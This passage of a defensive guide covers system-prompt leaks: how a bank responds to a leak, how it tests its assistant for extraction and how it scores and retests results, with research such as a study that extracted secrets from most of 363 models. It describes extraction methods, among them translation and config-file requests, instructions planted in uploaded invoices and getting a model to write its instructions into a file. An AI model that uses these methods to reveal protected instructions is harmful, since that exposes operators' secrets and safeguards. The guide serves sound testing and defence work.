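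OWASP's guide covers prompt leaks briefly. It lists system prompt leakage among the risks to a running model, recounts the Bing Chat leak and advises teams to watch for replies that reveal instructions or tool descriptions. For containment, it recommends using canary prompts and isolating or disabling access to any system prompt that may have been exposed. It also recommends rotating keys and other secrets used during the exposure, but has no step for replacing the prompt itself. Isolating the prompt would help if an open code repository were exposing it, but not if someone had already posted a copy online.

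The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, uses the phrase "prompt leakage" once in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), in a table of threats that monitoring can detect. None of the framework's six sample playbooks, or step-by-step plans for particular incidents, covers a leaked system prompt. The closest is for prompt injection through a user's messages, where the team suspends the session, alerts security staff and records the incident. CoSAI does advise organisations to keep past versions of the system prompt, and it lists updating the prompt among the ways to remove an incident's cause.

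A team therefore has to build its own procedure for responding to a prompt leak from general advice. That advice comes from experienced practitioners, but the frameworks don't measure how much it helps.

### An order of response

Example Bank could adapt the frameworks like this:

| Step | Owner | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Security duty officer | Nobody can act until the report reaches someone who can open an incident. |
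| Preserve the logs and prompt version | AI engineer | Later steps could change or delete them. |
| Confirm the leak | AI engineer | The reported text may be invented or out of date. |
| Assess what leaked | Security analyst and product owner | A leaked key needs a different response from a leaked tone rule. |
| Contain the damage | Incident lead | The assessment shows which features to restrict. |
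| Rotate the prompt and any secrets | Product owner for the prompt, payments team for the key | Containment gives the bank time to prepare a careful replacement. |
| Retest | Testers who didn't write the new prompt | The replacement may have the same weakness. |
| Monitor | Security operations team | Attackers can still use what they learned from the old prompt. |
| Review | Incident lead | The team now has a full record of what happened. |

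The owners partly follow CoSAI's chart of responsibilities. In that chart, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and an engineer runs the technical investigation. Legal staff are accountable for external communications, which the communications team carries out.

A small company won't have this many specialists. For organisations with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP's guide suggests a team of five to seven people who combine these duties with their usual jobs. At the essay company, one engineer might preserve the evidence, confirm the leak and rewrite the prompt, but someone else should retest it because the engineer may miss the same weakness again.

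The first step depends on outsiders having somewhere to send a report. CoSAI describes the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, in which an attacker took personal data on more than 106 million people. Capital One had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider. An outsider could also notice Example Bank's prompt on a website before the bank did. OWASP's guide recommends a dedicated email address, a phone number and a way to report anonymously.

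### Saving evidence before changing the prompt

When a prompt leaks, the product team will probably want to rewrite it immediately. The engineer should first save the exact text that was live at the time of the leak, including anything the application inserted into it. Otherwise the bank might compare the reported text with the wrong version and dismiss a genuine leak as invented.

The bank also needs the original conversation. CoSAI points out that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt. If the bank deletes the log and later repeats the attacker's messages, the model may refuse. The bank then couldn't tell whether the finder was mistaken or the model had answered differently.

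A useful record includes the user's messages, the raw replies, the model's version and settings, any retrieved documents and any tool calls. The engineer should also stop any automatic process that would delete these logs.

The logs can also help the bank work out how the prompt leaked. If the reported text matches the bank's prompt exactly but no logged conversation contains it, somebody may have found it in the mobile app or a support ticket. If the bank then changed only the chatbot, the new prompt could leak the same way. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead a team to underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

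The engineer can then test the new prompt with the messages that extracted the old one. Because the model's answers vary, a single refusal from the new version would show very little, so the engineer should send each message several times to both versions. If the old prompt leaks in six of ten attempts and the new one in none, the bank has some evidence that the change helped.

The bank may also need the record in court, as OpenEvidence did. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to weigh the possibility of prosecution against the cost of keeping evidence, and note that not every incident may need a formal chain of custody. They also recommend restricting access to incident records, which is especially important here because the record contains the prompt. Pasting the prompt into a ticket that the whole company can read could leak it again.

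### When to act before the investigation is finished

CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies before containing an incident, but a leaked access key is a good reason to contain first. CoSAI's sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials disables the keys before anyone audits the access logs. The two instructions are compatible as long as disabling a key leaves the record of its use intact.

Example Bank should therefore cancel the payment key as soon as someone recognises it in a report, without waiting to learn how it leaked. Cancelling the key over a mistaken report would interrupt transfers for a short time, but delaying after a real leak would give a thief more time to use it.

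OWASP's guide gives an example target of less than 15 minutes to begin containing a critical incident. The bank can meet that target at three in the morning only if someone on duty can cancel the key without waiting for a manager's approval.

Other containment measures need more thought because they affect customers. The bank could block the account that extracted the prompt, limit how many messages each user can send, or switch off `make_transfer` while the assistant keeps answering questions. These measures can't undo the leak, but they can make the leaked text harder to use.

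The bank might also want to leave the attacker's access open to see what they do next. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce evidence, but they advise consulting the legal department first and warn that the attacker could reach other systems during the delay. It might be acceptable to watch someone try to extract a tone rule, but not to let them keep a working payment key.

The review should also start early. CoSAI recommends holding it within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Nelson and colleagues say teams should often share lessons as soon as they find them. For example, if the bank discovers that developers also put a key in its loan assistant's prompt, the loan team needs to know the same day.

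### Talking to the finder, customers and the model provider

The bank should thank the finder, ask when and how they obtained the text, and request a copy. If the text contains a live key, the bank can ask them not to publish it until the key stops working. It shouldn't open with a legal threat, because someone who reports a leak in good faith is helping the bank, and a threat may discourage future reports. Like its assistant, the bank can decline to discuss details but shouldn't deny that the prompt is real.

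The bank doesn't need to tell customers about a leaked tone rule. If the fraud rule leaks, the bank could remind customers that a caller who tells them to hide the call from their bank is probably a fraudster. This would help them without confirming what the assistant checks for. If a leak exposes customers' information or puts their money at risk, the bank should tell them what happened and what they need to do. OWASP's guide advises choosing one spokesperson so that the organisation doesn't contradict itself.

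The model provider may also need to know, particularly if the attack got past its safeguards and could work against its other customers. But the bank can't leave the response to the provider. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's basic robustness and safety training, while organisations that build applications must manage their prompts, filter content and detect incidents. Nelson and colleagues recommend putting these responsibilities in the contract. The bank should agree with the provider before launch on whom to call and which logs the provider will keep.

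### When the law may require notice

A leaked prompt that contains only instructions will usually not trigger a personal data breach law, because it reveals nothing about a person. CoSAI's October 2025 list of reporting laws includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the breach notification laws of all 50 US states. If Example Bank's cleaned prompt leaked, the bank would have nothing to report under such laws.

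Some applications insert personal data into the prompt, such as a customer's name or account details, which can make a leak more serious. A customer who extracts a prompt containing only their own details learns nothing about anyone else. But if a stranger obtains it, the bank may have to notify a regulator and the customer. The same applies if the attacker also extracts private documents from the application's knowledge base, as Yang and colleagues did in some of their tests.

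A leaked credential usually isn't personal data, so the legal position depends largely on what it gives access to. If someone used the bank's key to read customers' payment records, the bank probably has a personal data breach. If the logs show that nobody used the key before the bank cancelled it, the case for notification is much weaker. If the bank kept no logs, its lawyers will have to decide without knowing whether anyone saw the records.

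Some organisations may have to report an incident even if no personal data leaked. CoSAI's list includes two such EU laws, DORA for financial institutions and NIS2 for critical infrastructure. Whether a prompt leak must be reported under them depends on how serious its effects are. A contract can also require notice, so the essay company might have to tell a school about a leak even if it doesn't have to tell a regulator.

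CoSAI also says that attacks on a model's confidentiality "are breaches", but cites no law that makes every such attack reportable. Its list covers only the United States and the EU, so a British bank would have to check UK law separately. Nelson and colleagues note that governments often introduce new notification rules. The bank should ask its lawyers to confirm the current duties and deadlines before launch and to track later changes, because it may have very little time to check after a leak.

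### How much preparation is worthwhile

A developer with a two-line prompt and no tools doesn't need a nine-step plan. Even a large organisation could waste time if it opened a major incident whenever someone posted a supposed prompt online. If it keeps saved versions of its prompt, an engineer can compare the posted text with them in a few minutes before deciding whether to open one.

Keeping logs has a more serious drawback. OWASP's guide warns that stored conversations may contain sensitive or confidential information. If Example Bank kept every chat indefinitely in case its prompt leaked, a leak of those chats could do far more harm than a leak of the prompt. CoSAI recommends privacy controls on logs and advises organisations to decide during system design how long to keep data. The bank could delete ordinary conversations after a fixed period and keep only those connected to an incident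 for longer.

CoSAI also recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an imagined attack. The bank could give its team an invented report and ask them to find the prompt that was live on a particular date, identify the conversation and cancel a test key.

Under this view, the bank should both test for extraction and run that exercise before launch. If nobody can work out which prompt was live last Tuesday, or the only person who can cancel the payment key is on holiday, the bank should delay the release until it fixes the problem.

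## Testing for extraction before launch

Before launching its assistant, Example Bank can run an extraction test, which is a planned set of attempts to extract its own prompt. The test can show whether the assistant reveals the bank's fraud rule to a customer who simply asks for it, which rehearsing the response to a leak would not show.

### Deciding what must not leak

The bank should begin with the full text that the running application sends to the model. For each part, it decides what would count as a leak and what a leak would mean for the release. SecureFlag describes a range of severity. At the low end, the hidden text contains no secrets or security rules. At the high end, it contains credentials, or the application depends on its secrecy to decide who may do what. Example Bank's list might look like this:

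| Part of the text | What counts as a leak | If the test finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys, other customers' details | Any appearance, even a fragment | Stop the release |
| Fraud rule | The wording or the substance | Delay the release and strengthen the defences |
| Tool names and inputs | The exact names or formats | Check the controls on the tool, then decide |
| Transfer limit, tone rule | Nothing | Go ahead |

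Nothing in the first row should be in the prompt, but the test may reveal that somebody has put it there.

The bank should agree on this list before it sees any results, because a team that has already announced a launch date will find it easy to decide afterwards that a few leaks are acceptable. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, also places setting thresholds before testing.

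### Describing the attacker

A visitor who can send five messages is a much weaker attacker than a customer who can upload documents and chat for hours. Example Bank might assume the attacker is a logged-in customer with the ordinary app, plenty of time and no access to the bank's code. Its testers should then use only what that customer can see.

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an existing extraction method recovered less of the prompt when a script passed on only the model's final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls. If the bank's testers use a developer's console that displays everything, they may record leaks that no customer could obtain.

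Li and colleagues also ran the method on 150 prompts, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. It did worse on longer, more structured prompts. The researchers then built a better method, which recovers the outline first and fills in each part afterwards. On chatbots, it improved fidelity (how closely the extracted prompt matches the original) by an average of 12.5% over earlier methods. The bank should therefore test its real prompt instead of a short stand-in, and shouldn't assume that a prompt that resists an old attack will resist newer ones.

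The testers also shouldn't know any secret strings in the prompt. If a tester types one into the chat and the assistant repeats it, the scoring program will record a leak that didn't happen. Serpa and colleagues avoided this in their study of secrets in system prompts by replacing the secret with a placeholder before their AI tester saw each reply.

### Choosing the attempts

Direct requests are the easiest attempts to make. They also let the bank check that its assistant declines honestly and doesn't deny having instructions. But an assistant can refuse every direct request and still leak its prompt to a slightly less direct one.

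In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive material. They kept the 46 that all seven of their models protected against direct questions, then asked for the same material in other forms, such as configuration files, simple ciphers or system logs. Structured file formats worked best, with success rates above 70% and often above 90%. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the bank shouldn't expect the same rates from a current model. The bank's tests should still include requests that present disclosure as reformatting, encoding or translation.

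Sahu and colleagues found that adding a single word to a request could substantially change its success rate. The bank should write several versions of each request and send each version several times.

When a test runs over several turns, the bank should also join the replies and score the whole conversation. If a tester collects the fraud rule in six harmless-looking pieces, a program that checks each reply separately may pass all six.

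The bank has good reason to test with both a fixed list of messages and an adaptive agent. It can rerun the list later to compare versions, but the list contains only what somebody thought of in advance. An adaptive agent is an AI tester that reads each refusal and chooses its next message accordingly, so it can find weaknesses that the list missed. Giskard's *Internal Information Exposure*, part of the documentation for a commercial testing product, describes an extraction probe of this kind.

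To test for extraction through planted documents, one tester prepares an invoice with hidden instructions, and another uploads it and asks an ordinary question about the amount due. The bank then has to check the chat reply and any link, file or message that the assistant sends, since the prompt might leak through any of them. Serpa and colleagues got the secret from three models by having them use a tool to write their instructions into a file.

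### Running the attempts against the whole product

Ready-made tools can save the bank a lot of work, but some test the model without the product around it. garak, a free scanner for weaknesses in language models, has an extraction test that combines direct requests, encoding tricks and role-play. By default, it gives the model 50 system prompts sampled from public collections and tries to extract them. This can help the bank choose between models. The default test doesn't cover the bank's own prompt, filters, documents or tools, any of which could prevent or cause a leak.

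Promptfoo, another testing tool, comes closer because its *Prompt Extraction Plugin* requires the developer's own system prompt. The plugin generates extraction attempts that suit the application, such as a message to a homework helper from someone claiming to be a new teaching assistant who needs to know how it works. It then grades the replies on five criteria, including whether they avoid revealing any details about the assistant's instructions or capabilities. That criterion is too strict for Example Bank, whose assistant should tell customers that it can make transfers and that the limit is £2,000. The bank would need to adjust the grading to match its own list.

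OWASP (2025) published the first version of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025, with repeatable test cases for applications, models, infrastructure and data. The guide lists 14 application tests, including one for prompt disclosure. It has separate tests for indirect prompt injection and sensitive data leaks, so a bank that ran only the disclosure test would probably miss instructions planted in an invoice.

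Whichever tools it uses, the bank should send the extraction attempts through the same app, login and filters that customers will use, with the same model version and settings. It should use test accounts and invented customer records so that a successful attempt can't expose a real customer's balance.

### Leaks that no conversation will reveal

Organisations install the program Open WebUI to give people a chat interface to language models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry published on 13 July in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes how the program exposed system prompts to ordinary users. When a user logged in, the interface automatically requested a list of available models. The response contained the models' names and the system prompts administrators had written for them.

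Anyone who looked at the data arriving in their browser could read the prompts without asking a chatbot anything. OSV rates the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10 and lists every version before 0.8.9 as affected.

Example Bank can look for such flaws by placing a random string, called a canary string, in the prompt. If the string appears elsewhere, the prompt has leaked. A tester logs in as an ordinary customer, records everything the app receives and searches the recording for the string. The bank should also search the unpacked mobile app, error messages, support tickets and any public code. Promptfoo has a related test for debugging interfaces that developers have left open, which can also expose a prompt.

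These checks are quick, and their results are easier to interpret than a chatbot's replies. If an interface sends the prompt at every login, a tester can find it by logging in once.

### Scoring the replies

A canary string is also the simplest way to score a conversation. The string is random, so the model is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance, and a plain text search will find it. The bank can put a different string in each part of the prompt to learn which part leaked. But a missing canary doesn't show that nothing leaked, because the model may disclose the fraud rule in its own words and leave the string out, or give the string in an encoded form.

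Measuring text overlap catches some leaks that a canary misses. garak takes every run of four consecutive characters in the system prompt and calculates the proportion that appear in the reply. It also has a stricter version that flags only close matches.

A short leak can matter more than a long one. The access key in Example Bank's original prompt makes up about 5% of the text. If the assistant gave the key in the middle of a French sentence, the overlap score would be close to 0.05, which looks like a pass. If it replied with only the key, garak would by default score the reply 0.95, because it treats a reply that is purely an excerpt from the prompt as a near-complete extraction. The key is exposed in both cases, so the bank should search for keys separately and treat any match as a failure.

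Overlap can also be high when the meaning is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of two supposed extractions of an instruction that tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One keeps almost all the wording but says the agent must refuse to do each of these things. The other gives the right instruction in different words, arranged in labelled fields.

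A common measure of overlap, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though other words may come between them. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The original has 22 words, counting "user's" as two. The reversed version has 28 and contains every word of the original in order except "should", so it scores $2 \times 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84$, or 84 out of 100. The faithful version has 22 words, including its field labels. It shares only six words with the original in order, counting "schedule" and "scheduled" as the same word, so it scores $2 \times 6 / (22 + 22)$, which is about 0.27, or 27 out of 100.

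An attacker would learn much more from the version that scored 27. Measures meant to capture meaning can have the same problem. BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, gives the reversed version 96.72 and the faithful one 86.53.

Li and colleagues also propose checking for key terms. They list the terms in the prompt that describe the assistant's identity, subject, operations and restrictions, then look for matches in the extracted text. This keeps filler such as "you are" from raising the score. They count more key terms in the faithful version than in the reversed one. The check would be useful for finding tool names, but it is less reliable for rules because the reversed version also mentions the calendar and the meetings.

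A person or a program has to read the reply to judge whether the fraud rule leaked. Sahu and colleagues gave a second model the system prompt, the attacker's message and the reply, and asked it whether anything had leaked, including fragments, paraphrases and encoded text. They then compared a random sample of its decisions with human labels. The bank should make the same comparison, and it shouldn't let the AI judge alone decide whether to release the product. Serpa and colleagues warn against leaving consequential decisions to such judges, because the text they read can contain instructions that change the verdict.

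A more practical test for a company worried about copying is to run the same model with the original prompt and with the extracted one, ask both ordinary questions and compare the answers. Li and colleagues call this measure functionality. If the essay company's extracted prompt produces nearly the same marks and comments as the original, a rival could use it, even if the two prompts share few words. Li and colleagues also measure how much an extracted prompt helps with later attacks, which is relevant to assessing a leak's impact.

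Some products check replies for leaks without having the original prompt. According to Escape's *Information Disclosure*, the documentation for another security scanner, the scanner confirms a leak when a reply contains phrases typical of system prompts, such as "Your role is". An outsider may have no better method. But a model can invent a convincing prompt full of such phrases, or leak a real one that contains none of them. Example Bank can avoid both errors by comparing the reply with its own prompt.

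The bank might combine these methods. A program would decode and translate the replies where necessary, search them for keys and canaries, and calculate the overlap. An AI judge would mark possible leaks of the fraud rule. People would read every reply that either of them flagged, and a random sample of the rest to look for leaks that both missed.

The reviewers should also check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions. IMDA pairs its tests for data leakage with tests of how helpful the responses are. An assistant that refuses to discuss transfer limits would do well in an extraction test, even though it fails to answer users' ordinary questions about them.

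### The Nevan study

In a project called Nevan, Serpa and colleagues tested far more models than earlier studies of this kind, which covered between two and ten. On 6 October 2026, they fixed a list of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character secret and told it never to reveal the secret in any form, including through translations or games.

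The tester was an AI agent (the coding tool OpenCode running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) that a researcher steered through a chat. A program counted a capture only when the complete secret appeared in a reply. The tester then moved on to the remaining models.

| Stage | Models captured |
|---|---|
| Techniques prepared at the start | 234 |
| Techniques taken from research papers | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
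| Researcher steering the agent through the hardest models | 1 |

That makes 296 captures. Another 50 models answered but never revealed the secret, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test with text, such as models that had gone offline or produced only audio. The leak rate here is the share of models that revealed the whole secret at least once. It was 82% for the full list and 86% without the discarded models. The researchers separately report four more captures, from models released after they had fixed the list.

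These percentages cover a catalogue that includes old models, niche role-play models and several versions of the same model. Each counts once, however many people use it. The study also used a system prompt alone, without the filters or tools that surround a commercial product.

A capture is still strong evidence about the model that produced it, even if the model refused a thousand other times, because the model disclosed a secret it was explicitly told to protect. The result doesn't show how often the model would do it again. It also doesn't show whether the model would protect a string more carefully if the prompt called it a customer's card number, because the researchers used only a string with no stated meaning.

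The results for the 50 uncaptured models are harder to interpret. These models include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, while the tester captured the secret from the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The steered stage alone produced only one capture in about 2,700 conversations, which is a good reason to think that many of the remaining models resist extraction better than the others. But the results show only that these particular attempts failed, and they all came from one tester who mostly used single messages.

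The scoring rule also didn't count partial leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is among the 50, although it disclosed part of its secret in one conversation. Serpa and colleagues found that it also responded differently to different fragments of text, which might let an attacker check guesses about the secret piece by piece. If Example Bank were choosing a model, it would want to know this, but it couldn't learn it from the label "uncaptured".

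The study also can't show which techniques work best, because the researchers didn't try them all on the same models. They first asked every model on the list for a French translation, which produced 116 first captures. They later asked for a simpler English version, which produced 67, but at most 247 models were left by then, all of which had resisted the French request. The raw counts therefore overstate the difference. The French request captured 32% of the models available and the English request captured at least 27%, probably from a harder group. The researchers acknowledge that a fair comparison would require trying both techniques several times on every model.

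The bank's own test can have the same problem. If its testers stop using a message as soon as another one works, they will learn that the prompt leaks but not which weakness to fix first.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose Example Bank makes 300 attempts and finds no leaks. The true leak rate per attempt could be zero, but it could also be small enough for the bank to have been lucky. To find out how large it could plausibly be, let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

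$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is just under 1%. Even a rate this low can leave the bank exposed to an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Real tests are often much smaller. An example in the documentation of NeuralTrust, a security company, runs 15 test cases against a banking assistant. Mindgard's *System prompt extraction*, the guide to another company's tool, warns that its more thorough mode sends about 100 to 150 extra requests. The table shows what a clean result from tests of various sizes would leave open:

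| Attempts without a leak | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a leak in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 150 | 2% | 86% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the true rate may be well below it, so a high figure there doesn't show that the assistant is vulnerable to extraction. But a clean run of 15 attempts is very little evidence that the assistant resists it, and the bank shouldn't treat such a run as a security check.

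All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker's messages resemble those in the bank, and neither assumption is safe. Sending one message 300 times reveals a lot about that message but almost nothing about others. A tester who sent 300 direct requests to the models that Sahu and colleagues tested might have calculated an upper bound of 1%, only for the first request for a configuration file to succeed.

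The assumption also fails when an attacker adapts, because each reply can improve the next attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per attempt, reaching 10% on the tenth. The attacker would have about a 43% chance of extracting the prompt within ten attempts, compared with less than 10% if the chance stayed at 1%. Adaptation doesn't always help this much, since the 2,700 conversations yielded only one capture. But the bank can't calculate an adaptive attacker's chances from the success rate of separate messages.

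The bank can measure them more directly by counting whole campaigns. It gives an adaptive agent 100 messages to extract the prompt, then clears the agent's memory and starts again. If 59 such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound is just under 5% per campaign. This takes 5,900 messages, about as many as the last row of the table, but it lets the agent learn from its failures within each campaign. The bound still applies only to attackers who work roughly as the agent does, so the bank should run some campaigns with a different model and some with human testers.

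## Repeating the test after each change

An extraction test measures one version of an assistant, with a particular prompt, model and settings. If any of these changes, the earlier result may no longer apply to the assistant that customers use. When ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, launched a method for continuous assessment, it argued that auditing an AI system at a single point in time is no longer enough if the system keeps changing. A passing result can also become outdated when the assistant stays the same, because attackers find new methods.

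### Changes that can alter leakage

The most common change is an edit to the prompt. Because each reply depends on the whole prompt, a new sentence about loans could affect how the model answers a request for its instructions. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite system prompts and found that small changes in wording and structure could make extraction much less successful, even without rules aimed at particular attacks. A careless edit could make extraction easier, and it could also add new information that might leak.

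A new model was trained differently, so it may answer requests that the old one refused. Sahu and colleagues found that requests with the same meaning often produced different outcomes across models. Newer models may resist extraction better overall, but Example Bank still has to test its own prompt on the new model.

The model's provider can also make changes without the bank knowing. It might update the model but keep the same name, or add hidden instructions of its own, as Willison suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-5. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the bank should choose one and test the next before switching to it.

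A new tool adds its description to the hidden text and may give the model another way to send that text out, such as writing it to a file. New documents can contain planted instructions. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1, suggests reassessing a model's risks after connecting it to a document retrieval system.

An output filter determines which of the model's leaks reach the customer. If the bank loosens the filter because it was blocking harmless answers, more leaks may get through even though the model behaves as before. A strict filter can also hide that an edit has made the model leak more. Testers should therefore save each reply before and after filtering.

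Sampling settings control how the application chooses among the model's possible next tokens. The main one is temperature, $T$. If two tokens have probabilities $p$ and $q$ at a temperature of 1, then the ratio between them at temperature $T$ is

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with a 99% chance of a refusal and a 1% chance of a disclosure at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the chance of a disclosure to about 4.5%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the chance to about 0.01%. But if disclosure is already the more likely opening, lowering the temperature increases its chance.

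### How often to test

The bank can't run its largest test every time someone corrects a comma, so it might use a schedule like this:

| When | What the bank runs | What this can find |
|---|---|---|
| After every edit to the prompt, tools, filter or settings | 50 fixed attempts and a search for keys | Large failures, such as a filter that someone switched off |
| Before a release or a change of model | 500 attempts and several campaigns by an adaptive agent | Smaller rises in the leak rate, and weaknesses that the fixed messages miss |
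| Every month, even if nobody has knowingly changed anything | The same 500 attempts, plus newly published methods | Changes by the provider, and new ways to attack the same assistant |

The short test can run automatically and catches serious mistakes quickly. If an edit raised the leak rate to 10% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one leak. A May 2025 ETSI guide describes similar automation for an example chatbot. The chatbot's developers test its resistance to common attacks before deployment, and check that its safeguards still work when they switch to a new major version of the model.

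Official advice on periodic testing is less specific. NIST suggests adversarial testing "at a regular cadence". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends assessing AI applications at least once a year and after significant changes. A year is a long time to wait if the provider can update the model at any time.

### Keeping some scenarios back

A fixed set of messages becomes less useful over time, partly because attackers' methods improve and partly because the bank's own developers may tailor the prompt to those messages. If message 31 extracts the fraud rule, a developer may add a sentence to the prompt that blocks it. The score improves, but a slightly different message might still work. After a year of such repairs, the test may show little except that the developers fixed the problems it had already found.

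The bank can check for this by hiding some scenarios from the people who tune the prompt. Suppose it writes 50 scenarios, holds back 20 at random, and tries each one ten times, as Yang and colleagues did with their queries. If six of the held-back scenarios leak and none of the visible ones do, the developers have probably tuned the prompt to the messages they could see. If visibility made no difference, all six leaking scenarios would fall in the held-back group by chance only about once in 400 draws.

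The testers should tell the developers what leaked and how often, but not which message caused the leak. If the developers need the message to fix the problem, the testers can move that scenario to the visible group and write a replacement.

Retesting works best if the testers don't also write the prompt. ETSI recommends independent security testers, and NIST suggests checking that people who run structured feedback exercises, such as attempts to break a model, aren't directly involved in developing that model.

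### Telling a real rise from luck

Suppose the bank edits its prompt, and leaks of the fraud rule rise from 2 in 500 attempts to 12 in 500. If the edit made no difference, each of the 14 leaks was equally likely to fall in either run, like the result of a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 and 12, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 14 + 91}{2^{14}} \approx 0.013.$$

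The numbers 1, 14 and 91 count the ways in which zero, one or two of the 14 leaks could fall in a particular run. Fisher's exact test, the standard version of this calculation, gives 0.012. A harmless edit would produce a result this uneven about once in 80 comparisons. This is good evidence that the edit increased leakage, though it doesn't mean there is a 99% chance it did.

A test of 50 attempts would probably have missed the problem. At the same leak rates, the bank would expect 0.2 leaks before the edit and 1.2 after it. The new prompt would have a 30% chance of not leaking at all in 50 attempts. The most likely result is a single leak, and a rise from zero to one could easily be luck. For $p$ to fall below 0.05, leaks would have to rise from zero to at least six, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Even with 500 attempts on each version, the bank would miss a real rise of this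 size about a quarter of the time.

As in the test before launch, repeated attempts with the same message aren't independent. If one message never worked before the edit and now works ten times out of ten, that message alone could account for the whole rise. The bank would have a serious weakness to fix, but little evidence that the prompt had become easier to extract in general. The testers should look at the results for each message before relying on the total.

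They should also test the old and new prompts on the same day. If they compare today's result with last month's, they can't tell whether the edit or a provider's update caused the difference.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless edit, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 harmless edits is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The bank could keep that chance under 5% by requiring $p$ to be below 0.0025, but it would then miss the rise from 2 to 12.

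A better approach is to hold back any edit that gives a $p$ below 0.05 and test both versions again with new attempts. A harmless edit has a 0.25% chance of failing twice, so the chance of a false alarm over 20 edits is again about 5%. The repeat test could also miss a real rise, so it should use more attempts than the first.

Leakage can also rise too gradually to detect by comparing each version only with the previous one. If leaks per 500 attempts go from 2 to 5, then 9, then 14, none of the three increases would be statistically significant, but comparing the last version with the first gives a $p$ of about 0.004. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with the one it launched.

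### Deciding whether to release

A release gate is a test result that a version must reach before it goes live. NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds and reviewing them as part of the decision to deploy. Example Bank might have separate gates for credentials, other confidential text and ordinary answers.

A single leaked key still blocks the release. To lift the block, the bank has to cancel the key and remove it from the prompt, even if a repeat test comes back clean.

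Before launch, the bank planned to delay the release if it found any leak of the fraud rule. Keeping this policy permanently would give the bank an incentive to test less, because a prompt that leaks in 0.4% of attempts has an 82% chance of passing a test of 50 attempts but only a 13% chance of passing one of 500.

The bank could instead require the 95% upper bound on the leak rate to be below 2%. The old prompt passes, because two leaks in 500 attempts give a bound of about 1.3%. The new prompt fails, because twelve leaks give a bound of about 3.9%. The bank can't pass by running a small test, since even 50 attempts without a leak give a bound of 5.8%.

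The 2% limit is an example. A determined attacker could still extract a prompt that passes, so the limit suits text whose exposure would be a setback but not a disaster. The bank should fix the figure in advance and count every attempt on the version it is testing. Otherwise a team could keep running the test until it passed. With a leak rate of 2.4%, a test of 50 attempts has a 30% chance of finding no leaks, so a team that ran it three times would have a 65% chance of getting that result at least once.

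Because of the gate for ordinary answers, a prompt can't pass by refusing everything. Yang and colleagues tested an output filter and defences that replace the prompt's text with learned numerical values. They found that both resisted extraction better than added instructions did, but made applications less useful.

On the day of the extraction test, the bank could ask the same version of the assistant 200 ordinary questions and require at least 190 good answers. Some questions should come close to the confidential material. For example, the assistant should still be able to explain why a transfer failed, warn a customer about scams, and admit that it has instructions it can't share.

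The bank should make an exception for urgent edits. If it finds a live key in the prompt, it should release a version without the key after the short test and run the full test afterwards.

### Recording each version

The bank can compare two versions only if it has kept both. ETSI's 2025 guide suggests recording the date of each prompt change, the user who made it and a description of it. For its example chatbot, ETSI also suggests backing up the prompts, allowing updates only through the automated release process, and alerting administrators when someone modifies an important safeguard. Such an alert could help a company catch an unauthorised edit like the one that preceded Grok's posts about South Africa.

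Each record should include the full prompt and the test results, as in this invented entry:

> In version 14 (3 December 2026), user 208 added two sentences about savings accounts. The model, tools, filter and temperature were unchanged. No keys leaked, but the fraud rule leaked in 12 of 500 attempts, up from 2 of 500 in version 13. Of 200 answers, 191 were good, compared with 192 in version 13. Version 14 was not released because the fraud rule's leak rate is over the limit.

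If version 14 had gone live without a test and its prompt had later appeared online, this record would help the bank identify the edit and return to version 13.

### Official requirements

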